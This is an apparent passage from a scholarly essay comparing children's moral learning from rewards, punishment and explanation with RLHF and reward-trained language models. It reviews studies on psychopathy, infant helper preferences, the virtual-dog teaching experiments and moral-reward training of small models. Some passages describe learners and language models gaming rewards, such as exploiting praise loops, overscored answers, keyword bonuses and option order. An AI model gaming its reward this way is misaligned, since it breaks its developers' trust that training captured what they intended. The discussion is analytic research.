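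At first, a child's distress at another person's crying is a Pavlovian response, because the child doesn't have to learn that crying is unpleasant. The child then learns to connect the unpleasant feeling with whatever caused the crying. After enough of these experiences, the thought of hitting someone is unpleasant even before anyone cries.

On this theory, when a boy hits his sister, her crying itself punishes him, so he can learn not to hit her even if no one scolds him. His aversion to hitting her would then be both a product of reinforcement and a response to her pain, as the parity reply requires.

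However, a victim's crying often doesn't stop a child from attacking again. When Gerald Patterson and colleagues observed nursery schools in the 1960s, they found that a child who attacked another and saw the victim cry or give way was likely to attack the same victim again. The attackers often got a toy this way, so they may still have disliked the crying, but the finding suggests that many small children want a toy more than they mind someone else's crying.

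The philosopher Shaun Nichols raises a different objection. Toothaches and earthquakes also make people cry, but nobody considers them morally wrong. A boy who sees his baby sister scream during a vaccination might come to dread vaccinations, but he doesn't usually conclude that the nurse is wicked. A reaction to distress can make an event seem bad, but it isn't enough to make someone judge an act wrong. Ayars makes a similar point with the example of the man who avoids cafés after a robbery.

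### What psychopathy shows

Psychopathy offers a way to test Blair's theory. People with this condition feel little guilt or empathy and often harm others. If the normal aversion to harm develops from a reaction to other people's distress, people who lack that reaction should not develop it.

There is some evidence that psychopathic people lack the usual response to other people's distress. In 1997 Blair and colleagues showed pictures to 18 psychopathic prisoners and 18 other prisoners and measured small changes in how much they sweated. The psychopathic prisoners reacted less than the others to pictures of people in distress, but about as much to threatening pictures.

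Psychopathic people may also learn less well from being punished themselves. In a 1986 experiment by Joseph Newman and David Kosson, prisoners had to find out by trial and error which numbers to respond to. Psychopathic prisoners kept responding to more of the numbers that lost them money than other prisoners did, but only when they could also win money on other numbers. When the task involved only losses, they learned to avoid them as well as the other prisoners. Their difficulty may therefore have more to do with attention than with punishment itself.

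In the learning model, a weak reaction to distress and slow learning from punishment have different effects. Suppose one child finds crying a tenth as unpleasant as most children do, and another finds it just as unpleasant as most but learns from it at a tenth of the usual rate:

| Child | Reward when someone cries | Learning rate | Value of hitting after 10 times | After 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
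| Typical | −1 | 0.2 | −0.89 | −1.00 |
| Weak reaction | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| Slow learner | −1 | 0.02 | −0.18 | −0.87 |

The slow learner eventually catches up, but the child with the weak reaction never does. Psychopathic adults have had decades to learn, so a weak reaction explains their indifference better than slow learning does. Slow learning from punishment is also fairly normal in childhood, yet ordinary nine-year-olds care whether they hurt people. In *Action initiation and punishment learning differ from childhood to adolescence*, Pauli, Brazil and colleagues (2023) gave 742 people aged 9 to 18 a game in which they won or lost points, and found that older participants learned faster from losses but not from wins.

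By about age four, most children treat moral rules differently from conventions. They say that talking during story time would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting someone would still be wrong. In 1995 Blair collected his most famous evidence by asking ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders about both kinds of rule. Only the non-psychopathic offenders made the usual distinction. The psychopathic offenders were also less likely to mention the victim's pain when explaining why an act was wrong.

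Blair's subjects treated talking in class like hitting, and said it would be wrong even with permission. One would expect people who don't care about victims to make the opposite mistake, and say that hitting is all right with permission. Blair suspected that his subjects wanted to convince the staff that they had reformed.

In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl designed a test in which prisoners could gain nothing by condemning everything to look good. They told 109 prisoners that exactly half the acts on a list were morally wrong, meaning wrong even if no rule or law forbade them, and asked them which ones. Prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores did no worse than the rest. Some of the traits that make up the score did predict performance, and so did IQ.

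This larger and better-designed study makes it doubtful that people need a normal reaction to distress to learn which acts others regard as morally wrong. It provides less evidence about whether they need one to care that an act is wrong. A prisoner can know that others consider hitting people morally wrong, much as an atheist can know what counts as a sin, and give this no weight when he is angry. The sorting task tests only one of Semler's three abilities, noticing what is morally significant. Blair's theory may still be right about the ability to treat another person's pain as a reason against acting.

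### What parents explain

If people can learn which acts are wrong without reacting normally to distress, they may learn it from what other people tell them. A parent whose child has hit another child can shout "Stop that!" or explain, "She's crying because you hit her and it hurt." The psychologist Martin Hoffman called the second approach induction, and argued that it does more for children's moral development than threats or punishment.

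One reason may be that the boy learns from an explanation that he was scolded because his sister was hurt, not because a parent was in earshot. If he already minds her pain, he may be able to apply this the next time, even when no parent is nearby.

In a 1979 study, Carolyn Zahn-Waxler, Marian Radke-Yarrow and Robert King had the mothers of 16 toddlers record incidents at home for nine months. Toddlers whose mothers explained, with feeling, how they had hurt someone were more likely to make amends, and also more likely to comfort people whose distress they had not caused. Calm explanations seemed to have less effect, so the mothers' emotion may have been part of what worked, which would make the explanation partly a punishment.

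Celia Brownell and colleagues reported in 2013 that toddlers helped and shared more if their parents talked with them about the emotions in picture books. How often parents asked the child to name or explain a feeling mattered more than how often they explained it themselves.

Both studies found correlations, and the causation could run the other way, since it's easier to discuss feelings with a child who is already interested in them. Parents in some places also explain less. Columbia Gorge News reported in 2026 on a Durham University study of mothers asking infants to do simple tasks. British mothers tended to encourage and explain, while Ugandan mothers more often gave direct orders, such as "Put the pen in the box now!" Children in both countries learn to be helpful, so they can presumably do it without much explanation.

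### Inferring a rule from examples

Even parents who explain a lot don't spell out exactly what a rule covers. A child who hears "Don't hurt your sister" still has to work out whether this includes letting her get hurt. Nichols and colleagues argue in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016) that children can infer this from the examples they come across.

Suppose the boy is considering two rules. The narrow one, "don't hurt her", covers ten ways he could hurt her. The broad one, "don't let her get hurt", covers those ten and another ten in which he only fails to prevent an injury. If each kind of incident is equally likely, a given scolding has a 1 in 10 chance of being for, say, pinching under the narrow rule and a 1 in 20 chance under the broad one. So each scolding for something he did doubles the odds in favour of the narrow rule.

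If he starts out undecided, he will be 89 per cent confident in the narrow rule after three such scoldings and 97 per cent confident after five, because under the broad rule it would be a suspicious coincidence for all the scoldings to concern things he had done. But one scolding for standing by while she climbed onto a wobbly chair would eliminate the narrow rule.

Nichols and colleagues tested whether adults reason like this by giving them examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule. When every example involved someone causing something to happen, participants tended to conclude that the rule didn't forbid letting it happen. When some examples involved letting it happen, they inferred a broader rule. The researchers also found, in recordings of parents talking to small children, that almost all the parents' corrections were about things the children had done.

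Nichols's account offers an alternative to stored values and Crockett's reflex in explaining why people think causing harm is worse than allowing it. It holds that people have drawn a sensible conclusion from one-sided examples. It could also explain where people get the rule against intentional harm that Ayars thought they must be using in the footbridge case.

The boy also learns from scoldings in this account, but he uses them as evidence. How unpleasant they are hardly matters, and he can learn as much from overhearing a cousin's scolding as from getting one himself. He might even treat a scolding as a message about what his parents want. A model-free learner, by contrast, learns from how bad the scolding feels, and there is little evidence that people learn in a model-free way from watching others.

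Nichols's experiments used adults and trivial rules, so they show that people can learn this way, but not whether three-year-olds do. Working out what a rule forbids also doesn't make anyone want to obey it. Nichols thinks moral rules affect people especially strongly because they forbid things people already find upsetting, so the theory still needs something like the reaction to distress that Blair describes.

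### Are people born with a psychology for norms?

Some researchers think people are born ready to learn and obey rules. In an influential theory, Sripada and the philosopher Stephen Stich proposed two inborn mechanisms. One identifies the local rules, and the other stores them and makes people want to follow them as ends in themselves.

*Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2023) sets out the evidence for this view before proposing an alternative. Every known culture has norms. Three-year-olds protest when a puppet plays a game differently from how an adult played it, and six-year-olds will give something up to punish someone who has divided things unfairly between two other people. Adults tip in restaurants they will never visit again.

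Heyes thinks people genetically inherit only general-purpose ways of learning, such as reinforcement learning, which other animals share and which are useful for many things besides norms. These account for the automatic side of following and enforcing norms. Children then build the more deliberate side, such as reasoning about rules and commenting on other people's behaviour, by interacting with others. Heyes calls this deliberate side a "cognitive gadget", which people inherit through culture. If this is right, parents and teachers pass on the ability to think about rules as well as the rules themselves.

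The tipping example fits both views. Someone who has had years of smiles for tipping and frowns for not tipping will have a high stored value for it, and will keep tipping even in a town they are only passing through. To an observer, this behaviour looks the same as following the norm for its own sake. People can also come to want something for its own sake after first wanting it only for what it brought.

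The six-year-olds who punish unfairness are harder for a reinforcement account to explain, because they lose something by doing it. They may have seen adults punish unfairness, or been praised for objecting to it. To decide between the theories, researchers would need to know how much children see and hear about norms before they start enforcing them. Heyes presents the gadget theory as a framework for testing such questions and does not claim to have shown that it is correct.

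Babies have had little time to learn, so their choices might show whether moral evaluation is innate. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden character struggling to climb a hill. A second character pushed it up, and a third pushed it back down. When the infants could reach for either the second or the third character, 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 of the six-month-olds chose the one that had helped. Many people took this as evidence that moral evaluation is innate.

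Later attempts to repeat the result have often failed. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) found that only 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper, although Hamlin had given the researchers detailed advice on the procedure. The largest test, reported in *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* (Lucca and colleagues, 2025), combined results from 567 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months in 37 laboratories, as part of the international ManyBabies network. In the condition that matched the original experiment, 49 per cent chose the helper, about what would be expected by chance.

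Infants may still prefer helpers in other situations. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, used online puppet shows in which one puppet returned a lost ball and another took it away. Eleven-month-olds looked longer at the puppet that always returned the ball, but did not reliably favour the more helpful puppet if either puppet acted out of character even once. Woo and colleagues add that infants still prefer helpers on average across all published studies, including the failures. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, say that the ManyBabies result is hard to interpret because the hill scenario, or even some effect of the pandemic, could be responsible.

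The hill experiment is therefore now only weak evidence for an innate moral sense. But its failure isn't evidence that children learn morality from reward, since concern for others could be innate and still not appear until the second year. A baby might also prefer to look at a helpful puppet without caring about the puppet that lost its ball.

Reinforcement is therefore most convincing as an explanation of how children come to dislike particular ways of hurting people. A child who minds other people's crying can learn from it to avoid hitting and pinching, even when no adult is near. Reinforcement may also strengthen a child's habit of helping. It doesn't explain why children mind the crying, or why rewarding toddlers with cubes made them less helpful. Nichols's theory better explains how children learn what a rule covers.

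Defenders of the parity reply can cite the aversion to hitting as a case where people learn to respond to a moral reason through reinforcement. But for a child who learns this way, the victim's distress is itself the punishment, whereas in RLHF, harm to someone affects the reward only if a rater notices and cares.

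## Rewards and punishments as messages from a teacher

When a father scolds his son for hitting, he may be trying to make hitting unpleasant or to tell the boy that hitting is wrong. The update rule describes only the first case, in which the scolding is an unpleasant result of hitting, like a burn from touching a hot stove. If the boy takes the scolding as a message, what he learns depends on what he thinks his father meant.

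Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), studied whether people who teach with rewards and punishments intend them as reinforcement or as communication. They asked volunteers to train a virtual dog. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), ran further experiments, including some in which the dog actually learned from the training.

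Both papers compare two hypotheses. If people use feedback as reinforcement, they should give it so that a learner seeking the most reward ends up doing the right thing. If they use it as communication, they should reward a step to signal that it was right, punish a step to signal that it was wrong, and expect the learner to work out the rest. Both hypotheses predict the same feedback when someone teaches a single act, such as pressing a lever, so the researchers needed a task with several steps.

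### A dog that never goes home

The volunteers had to teach the dog to walk from tile 1 to the house along the numbered path, without entering the garden:

| 3 | 4 | House |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Garden | Garden |
| 1 (start) | Garden | Garden |

After each step, they chose a response on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (1), with scolding at −0.5, doing nothing at 0 and praise at 0.5.

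Suppose a teacher called Carla praises the dog for every step towards the house (worth 0.5), gives it treats when it goes in (worth 1), and does nothing when it steps back along the path. A dog that walks straight home is praised three times and gets the treats, for a total of 2.5, and the day ends. But from tile 4 it could instead step back to tile 3 and then forward again for another 0.5. Two of these round trips earn as much as the treats, and the dog can keep making them. If its discount factor is 0.9, going back and forth forever is worth 0.45 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.37, while going into the house is worth 1. A reward-maximising dog with any discount factor above about 0.78 will stay outside.

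Carla could scold the dog for stepping back, so that each round trip earns 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The dog can then walk in a circle instead:

| Steps | Carla's response | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| From tile 1 to 2, 3 and 4 | Praise, three times | +1.5 |
| Down into the garden, then down again | Scolding, twice | −1.0 |
| Left, out of the garden to tile 1 | Praise | +0.5 |
| Whole lap | | +1.0 |

Four of the six steps are correct, so the dog gets a net reward from each lap. To stop this, Carla would have to shock the dog for its steps in the garden, or praise it much less on the way.

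A dog that treats praise as information has no reason to go round in circles. Ho and colleagues modelled such a dog as a Bayesian learner. In their model, a response of size f multiplies the dog's odds that a step was correct by e^(2f). On tile 1 the dog can go only up or right. If it starts out undecided, praise for going up makes it 73 per cent confident that up is correct, and a second round of praise raises that to 88 per cent. Once it knows the right step on each tile, it walks to the house, because it would learn nothing new from more praise.

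### How people trained the dogs

In the first experiment, 39 people responded to 24 single steps, each by a different dog, which together covered every possible move. Their average responses would have given a dog a total reward of 1.20 per lap of the circle. Ho and colleagues found that 36 of the 39 created at least one loop that a dog could repeat to gain reward, even judged by their own answers about which mixtures of scolding and praise a dog would think worthwhile. Only one person gave the kind of feedback that a reward-maximising dog would need.

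The communication hypothesis didn't fit everyone well either. One large group rewarded any step onto the path, including steps away from the house. They seem to have been showing the dog where it was allowed to walk, which neither hypothesis had predicted.

Ho and colleagues tested whether people use words to communicate but biscuits to reinforce. They let 40 people give only physical responses (a shock, a tap, a rub or a biscuit) and another 40 give only verbal ones. The feedback of 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second contained loops of actions that earned more reward than punishment, so people used shocks and biscuits in much the same way as words.

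In the next experiment, 37 people trained one dog for eight days. The dog followed a script, improving gradually and then walking the circle on the last day. It earned 0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 people gave it a net reward. When another 41 people trained a dog that then performed perfectly for seven days, the average lap earned only 0.19, not significantly different from zero. This is the result that best fits the reinforcement hypothesis, because a good trainer would wean a dog off rewards. But it also fits the communication hypothesis, since there is little point in repeating a message the dog has understood.

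The last three experiments, with 180 people each, used learners that responded to the feedback. Some maximised reward, through either model-free or model-based learning, and others treated the feedback as signals. People taught all of them to stay on the path. They could also teach the learners that treated feedback as signals to go into the house, but they often failed with the maximisers, which stayed on the path collecting praise. The model-based maximisers were harder to train than the model-free ones because they could plan, which made them better at finding and exploiting a loop that kept earning praise. People didn't cut back their praise when the learners did this.

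One of the three experiments replaced the dog with Alex, a four-year-old with muddy feet who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet. The results were much the same.

The maximisers could learn the task. In simulations, a teacher who gave a large reward for entering the house, and none for the steps before it, could train every kind of learner. The maximisers failed in the experiments because few people teach this way.

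### What a learner gains from the teacher's intention

In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) propose a theory of why learners benefit from treating feedback as a message. They argue that a learner can pursue praise as a reward and also use it to find out what the teacher knows or cares about. In the standard account, the learner's reward function is fixed and praise is only one more reward to pursue.

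In the main example, a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys. She might conclude that sharing leads to something she already wants, such as friends, even though she can't yet see how. Or she might come to enjoy sharing for its own sake, in which case she has changed her reward function to match her father's.

Either way, she has a reason to go on sharing when her father isn't there. If she were only pursuing praise, the value she assigned to sharing would fall each time she shared without getting any. For the Bayesian learner, her father's silence is a response of size 0. It multiplies the odds by e^0, or 1, so her belief doesn't change.

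A child can also learn about things that nobody has rewarded or punished. Ho and colleagues describe a toddler who climbs onto a chair to reach the kitchen counter, where there is a butcher's knife. His mother punishes him while he is still on the chair. If he asks himself why, he can work out that she doesn't want him to climb onto the counter or touch the knife either. A learner that only noticed which things occur together might just as easily start avoiding the fridge. A learner can also use feedback on one act to judge the alternatives, as when players call out "warmer" and "cooler" to guide someone to a hidden object.

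This theory could explain why animals, which learn readily from rewards, seldom seem to use them to teach one another. If animals are poor at inferring what a teacher intends, teaching them by reward is inefficient. The theory could also explain why people had trouble training early learning machines. The trainers created reward loops, and they stopped giving feedback once a machine had learned its task, which led the machine to unlearn it.

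Reading his father's intentions would help the boy who hits his sister. If he takes the scolding to mean that his father thinks hitting is wrong, he can apply that lesson even when no parent can hear, because his father's opinion hasn't changed.

But he also has to care what his father thinks. The researchers programmed the signal readers in the experiments to do what their teachers wanted, but a child can ignore a message. Even if he obeys, "Dad is against it" is a different reason from "it hurts her". To learn the moral reason, he has to work out why his father objects, as the toddler on the chair does.

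### Evidence about learners

The dog experiments show how people teach, but not how children learn. To connect the two, Ho and colleagues argue that children and dogs probably read feedback as communication. Both are good at maximising rewards, so if they treated feedback as something to maximise, people would be very bad at teaching them, yet people do manage to teach them.

Another possibility is that real learners find loops tiring. The simulated learners maximised only feedback. With an effort penalty of 0.2 per step, the average lap in the first experiment would have yielded no net reward. A real dog also wants food, so careless feedback may work well enough even on an animal that does maximise reward. Ho and colleagues left such motives for future work, along with the question of whether parents create loops that children exploit, for example by tipping out a box of toys to earn praise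 for tidying them up.

Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, come closer to the learner's side. In four experiments, they found that people:

- expect a harmless punishment that communicates a message to work as well as a harmful one;
- prefer the harmless kind in some situations;
- readily look for the message in a punishment;
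- expect the recipient to learn more when the message is easier to work out.

If punishment taught only through the harm it does, a harmless punishment would have a reward of 0 and teach nothing. But most of these findings concern what people expect, and their expectations could be wrong. For example, a parent may be sure that a disappointed look will stop a child from drawing on the wall, but the child may do it again the next day.

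People don't always punish to send a message. In a Yale study reported by Medical Xpress (2020), 251 children aged four to seven watched a video of a child tearing up someone else's artwork. They could take away the culprit's iPad, but only by giving up their own. Of these children, 26 per cent chose to punish the culprit even when the culprit would never find out why.

A punishment can also convey something the punisher didn't intend. In *What people learn from punishment* (2025), Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe tested what onlookers infer. According to MIT's *Learning from punishment*, participants judged an authority in an imaginary society, and the act it punished, before and after seeing the punishment. Their earlier beliefs about both affected how much they changed their minds. Radkani and colleagues show that people who reason sensibly can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same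 punishment.

The same reasoning can apply to someone who receives a punishment. Suppose a teacher scolds a boy for running in the corridor. He thinks it equally likely that the teacher is fair or dislikes him. A fair teacher would scold 90 per cent of wrong acts and 10 per cent of harmless ones, while a teacher who dislikes him would scold half of everything he does. Bayes' rule then gives these results:

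| What the boy believes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| *If he already suspects running is wrong:* | | |
| Running is wrong | 90% | 95% |
| The teacher dislikes him | 50% | 38% |
| *If he thinks running is probably harmless:* | | |
| Running is wrong | 10% | 21% |
| The teacher dislikes him | 50% | 74% |

In the second case, he learns more about the teacher than about running. A scolding of −1 would lower the value that a simple reward maximiser assigns to running by the same amount in both cases.

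There is less direct evidence about children. Ho and colleagues cite a 1978 study by Rushton and Teachman, in which boys aged 8 to 11 learned through praise or scolding whether to donate their winnings, and still acted on what they had learned two weeks later. In a 2011 study by Cooke and colleagues, adults rewarded children for eating a vegetable they disliked. Three months after the rewards stopped, these children were still eating more of it than other children.

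These effects lasted, but neither study shows that the children interpreted the rewards as messages. A stored value should not change during two weeks with no chance to donate, and children who eat a vegetable often enough may come to like the taste.

Work by Kochanska and colleagues in 1995 is more suggestive. They found that young children were more likely to follow their mothers' rules in private if the mothers had used mild, infrequent feedback. A simple reinforcement account would predict that stronger, more frequent feedback works better. But naturally obedient children need less scolding, which could explain the correlation.

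If children look for the meaning of a reward, this might also explain why toddlers who received toy cubes for helping later helped less. They may have taken the cubes to mean that helping was a job.

### Reward models

The experiments weaken the claim that humans and reward-trained AI learn morality by the same mechanism. A child who treats a scolding as information and an algorithm that maximises a number can learn different things from the same signal. Finding that both learned from rewards and punishments therefore doesn't show that they learned in the same way.

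However, machines can also treat feedback as evidence about what a teacher wants. The signal readers that learned to enter the house were computer programs, and RLHF partly works this way. In its usual form, raters choose between two answers, and developers fit a reward model to predict their choices. A common formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the answers' scores. If raters choose A 73 per cent of the time, the reward model learns to score A one point higher than B. At this stage, the ratings are evidence about what people want, much as praise was for the Bayesian dog.

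The language model then trains against the reward model, and its policy shifts towards answers that score highly. At this stage it is more like the dog that walks in circles. If each answer gets a single score at the end, the language model can't raise its score by going back and forth, but it can find answers that the reward model scores too highly, much as the simulated driving agent learned to make choices that looked heroic.

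A child who adopts a parent's values may also go through two stages. *Social is special* proposes that the daughter first works out what her father cares about and then pursues it herself. If she wrongly concludes that he cares about looking generous, she may share her toys only when there are guests. RLHF is therefore closer to human social learning than a simple comparison with conditioning suggests.

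The daughter can correct her mistake if she notices that her father is pleased when she shares in private, or if he explains what he meant. Developers usually train a language model against a fixed reward model until they collect new ratings. Even then, a rater's choice of one answer over another doesn't show whether they preferred it because it would help someone or because it sounded caring.

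## Language models trained with moral rewards

In ordinary RLHF, the reward reflects many raters' choices, and nobody writes down what it represents. A few researchers have instead designed moral rewards themselves. Because they know what they rewarded, they can more easily check what the model learned.

### How reward changes a language model

A language model does most of its learning before it receives any reward. Developers train it on a huge amount of human text, and it learns to predict which word, or piece of a word, comes next. It can then give a probability to any answer to any question. In reward training, the model writes some answers, a rater or a program scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more probable.

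The basic update is called the policy gradient:

θ ← θ + αA∇log π(answer | question)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine what it writes, and π(answer | question) is the probability it gives to an answer. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of parameter change that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest, and α is a learning rate, as before. A is the *advantage*, the answer's score minus a benchmark, such as the average score of the model's other answers to the same question. The update makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The advantage plays much the same role as the prediction error in the boy's scoldings, but it changes the answer's probability directly, without first updating a stored estimate of how good the answer is.

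Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to read their partner's messages, and the model can give only two answers. It says "Go ahead" 80 per cent of the time and "No, that would betray their trust" 20 per cent of the time. It writes each answer once, and a rater gives 1 to "No" and 0 to "Go ahead". The advantages are 1 − 0 = 1 and 0 − 1 = −1. For simplicity, suppose the model has just one parameter for each answer, and softmax with β = 1 turns these into probabilities. With α = 0.5, the two updates together raise the parameter for "No" by 0.5 and lower the other by 0.5, which multiplies the odds of "No" by e, or about 2.72. If the same thing happens twice more, the model will have changed its usual advice:

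| Updates | Probability of "No" | Probability of "Go ahead" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 65% | 35% |
| 3 | 83% | 17% |

Once the model almost always answers the question with "No", nearly all its responses get the same score. The advantages are then close to zero, so the model learns very little more from the reward.

A real model doesn't have a separate parameter for each answer. Any change that makes "No" more likely here also affects its answers to other questions, and the reward doesn't determine how. The model might give more weight to trust, or it might become more likely to answer "No" to every question.

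### Two meanings of "model-free"

Engineers call this kind of algorithm model-free because it updates the policy from scores, without learning a separate model that predicts how the world will respond. Psychologists use the term to describe what a learner knows rather than how it was trained.

Before model-free training begins, a language model has already learned from text what usually leads to what, whereas the rat that kept pressing the lever may have relied only on a stored number. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) suggest in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* that the pretrained model can act as a common-sense model of the world, though they note that researchers still debate how much common sense such models have.

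It would take something like the devaluation test to find out whether a trained model chooses out of habit or takes consequences into account. A model may consider consequences even if developers trained it with a model-free algorithm, and it may be able to describe the consequences of an act without considering them when it chooses.

### What models know before any reward

Much of a chatbot's moral knowledge may also come from predicting text. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tested four open models trained only to predict text. They asked the models whether everyday claims were true, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice." When asked directly, one model did barely better than chance.

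They then used an algorithm that searches for the most coherent set of true-or-false labels according to the model, meaning that each label is easy to predict from the others and none contradict each other. No human told the models which labels were right. In all four models, at least 81 per cent of the labels matched people's judgments, a higher share than the chatbot versions of the same models achieved when asked directly. On everyday cases from a second benchmark, one model's accuracy rose from 67 to 96 per cent. The models did less well at judging which of two situations was more pleasant, and two of the four reached only 60 per cent.

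Both benchmarks draw on material that was public before developers trained these models, so the training data may have included some of the answers. Matching popular verdicts also shows only that a model can predict what people tend to think. Still, if a model can label most everyday cases correctly without reward training, it probably didn't learn from reward which acts people consider wrong.

This affects the fourth step of the parity reply, that some AI systems acquire their moral dispositions through reinforcement learning. In terms of Lazar's distinction, a model may learn which acts the reasons support mostly from prediction, as Railton suggested, while reward changes what it is disposed to say and do. The volunteers in the shock experiment already minded hurting a stranger, but there is little reason to think that a model that can only predict text minds this, even though it has a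 lot of information about what hurts people.

### Telling competence from imitation

Researchers need a way to tell whether reward has made a model sensitive to moral reasons or has only changed its answers. The roadmap by Haas and colleagues in *Nature* distinguishes moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, interviewed co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, and describes the tests the group proposes.

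The main idea is to test a model by varying both morally relevant and morally irrelevant features of a case. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but it's usually fine if the lie protects a surprise party. Whether one lies on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A competent model should change its verdict when the party is added but not when the day changes. The cases also have to be new, because models' training data includes the standard dilemmas and commentary on them.

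Morally irrelevant details often affect language models' moral judgments. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that just relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could affect them.

Other tests examine the model's reasoning. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) proposes challenging each step of a model's moral argument, on the theory that imitated reasoning will fail when someone questions a particular inference. *Discerning What Matters* criticises tests that point out the morally relevant facts in advance, since such tests can't show whether a model would have identified those facts unaided. It also says that few tests check whether a model can identify when it needs more information. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring competence by structural conditions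 that don't require comparison with human answers.

A model that has read many arguments may be able to defend every step of a bad one, so questioning its reasoning could mostly measure fluency. Varying the facts of a case avoids this problem because the tester can look at the model's decisions without having to trust its explanations. May doesn't think current systems have moral competence but says future ones might. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the answer also depends on how we define moral competence. If it requires concern for others, current models don't have it, however well they do on these tests.

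### Rewarding cooperation

Tennant and colleagues trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model, to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player gets more points by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if both cooperate than if both defect. The prompt didn't name the game and called the moves "action1" and "action2", to keep the model from relying on text about the prisoner's dilemma in its training data.

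They trained versions of the model with different rewards:

- **Selfish:** the model's own points.
- **Utilitarian:** the two players' points added together.
- **Rule-based:** −3 for defecting against a player who cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.

The opponent played tit-for-tat, copying the model's previous move. The selfish model learned to defect, even though it would have earned 3 points a round by cooperating and only 1 by defecting. Its reward for each move counted only that round's points. The utilitarian model learned to cooperate. The rule-based model almost completely stopped defecting against cooperators, and came to cooperate more generally, although its reward didn't require that. When Tennant and colleagues gave a selfish model one of the moral rewards halfway through training, it partly unlearned its selfishness.

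They then tested the models on four other games with different payoffs, using new labels for the moves and an opponent that played at random. One of these games rewards both players for defecting together:

| Moves (model, opponent) | Prisoner's dilemma: points | Total | New game: points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 4 | 4 | 0, 0 | 0 |
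| Defect, cooperate | 4, 0 | 4 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 2 | 4, 4 | 8 |

If the opponent cooperates half the time, cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma produces an average total of 5 points and defecting produces 3. In the new game, cooperating produces 1 and defecting produces 4, so a model that maximized the total would switch to defecting. The utilitarian model still cooperated almost every time, as it did in the other games.

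This is close to a devaluation test, and the model behaved like the overtrained rat. The prompt stated the new payoffs, but they didn't affect its choice. Tennant and colleagues suggest this happened because cooperation was always the best policy during training. Aiming for the highest total and always cooperating therefore earned the same reward, and the model learned to cooperate, which was simpler.

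The rule-based model did better. In all five games, it mostly defected after the opponent defected but almost never after the opponent cooperated, so it was responding to the opponent's last move, which its rule mentions. But a model that had only learned to copy that move would also never break the rule, so the result doesn't show that the rule-based model had learned anything about fairness or betrayal.

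Further tests suggest that the models had partly learned to respond to labels and layout. When Tennant and colleagues kept the original labels but swapped their meanings, the selfish model looked very moral because it kept choosing "action2", which now meant cooperating. They also described the dilemma as a choice between cleaning the house with a flatmate and leaving the flatmate to do it alone. The models' choices were then closer to random, though they still leaned the way they had been trained.

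The moral rewards changed the model's behaviour, and the change carried over to new games. But the utilitarian model didn't respond when the payoffs that determined its reward changed. It had only about two billion parameters, so it may have been too small to take them into account.

### Rewarding moral vocabulary

An and Du (2025), in *MoralReason*, used a wider range of cases, starting with 680 dilemmas on which people disagree, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. They had Claude Sonnet 4 choose an option for each dilemma by utilitarian reasoning, by deontological reasoning (based on duties and prohibitions) and by virtue ethics (based on character). The choices differed on 171 of the dilemmas. For each approach, An and Du separately trained a four-billion-parameter model on 119 of these and tested it on another 50.

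The model got 3 points for choosing the option that fitted the approach, −1 for choosing the other and −3 if its choice was unclear. It also got 0.3 points, up to a total of 2, for each word in its reasoning that appeared on a list of keywords for that approach. A wrong choice with the full keyword bonus therefore earned 1 point, less than the 3 points for a right choice with no keywords. The model needed to choose correctly to get the highest reward, but keywords earned it extra points whether or not they contributed to its reasoning.

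An and Du measured how far the model's choices on the test dilemmas favoured each approach, using scores that add up to 1. Training raised the utilitarian score from 0.207 to 0.964 and the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657. Training on virtue ethics didn't improve on the starting score of 0.586. These are the models' best scores at any point in training, and the deontological score fell after its peak, so they somewhat overstate the effect of training.

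The test dilemmas were new and the prompts didn't mention any moral theory, so the model had learned more than a list of answers. But it may have learned something that only correlates with utilitarian choices, such as the order of the options. The first option fitted deontology in about 508 of the 680 dilemmas and utilitarianism in about 398. The two approaches disagree in only 171 dilemmas, so the utilitarian choice must have been the second option in at least about 110 of those. A model that learned to prefer the second option would therefore look fairly utilitarian even if welfare played no part in its choices. Swapping the order of the options would show how much of the improvement comes from such a preference.

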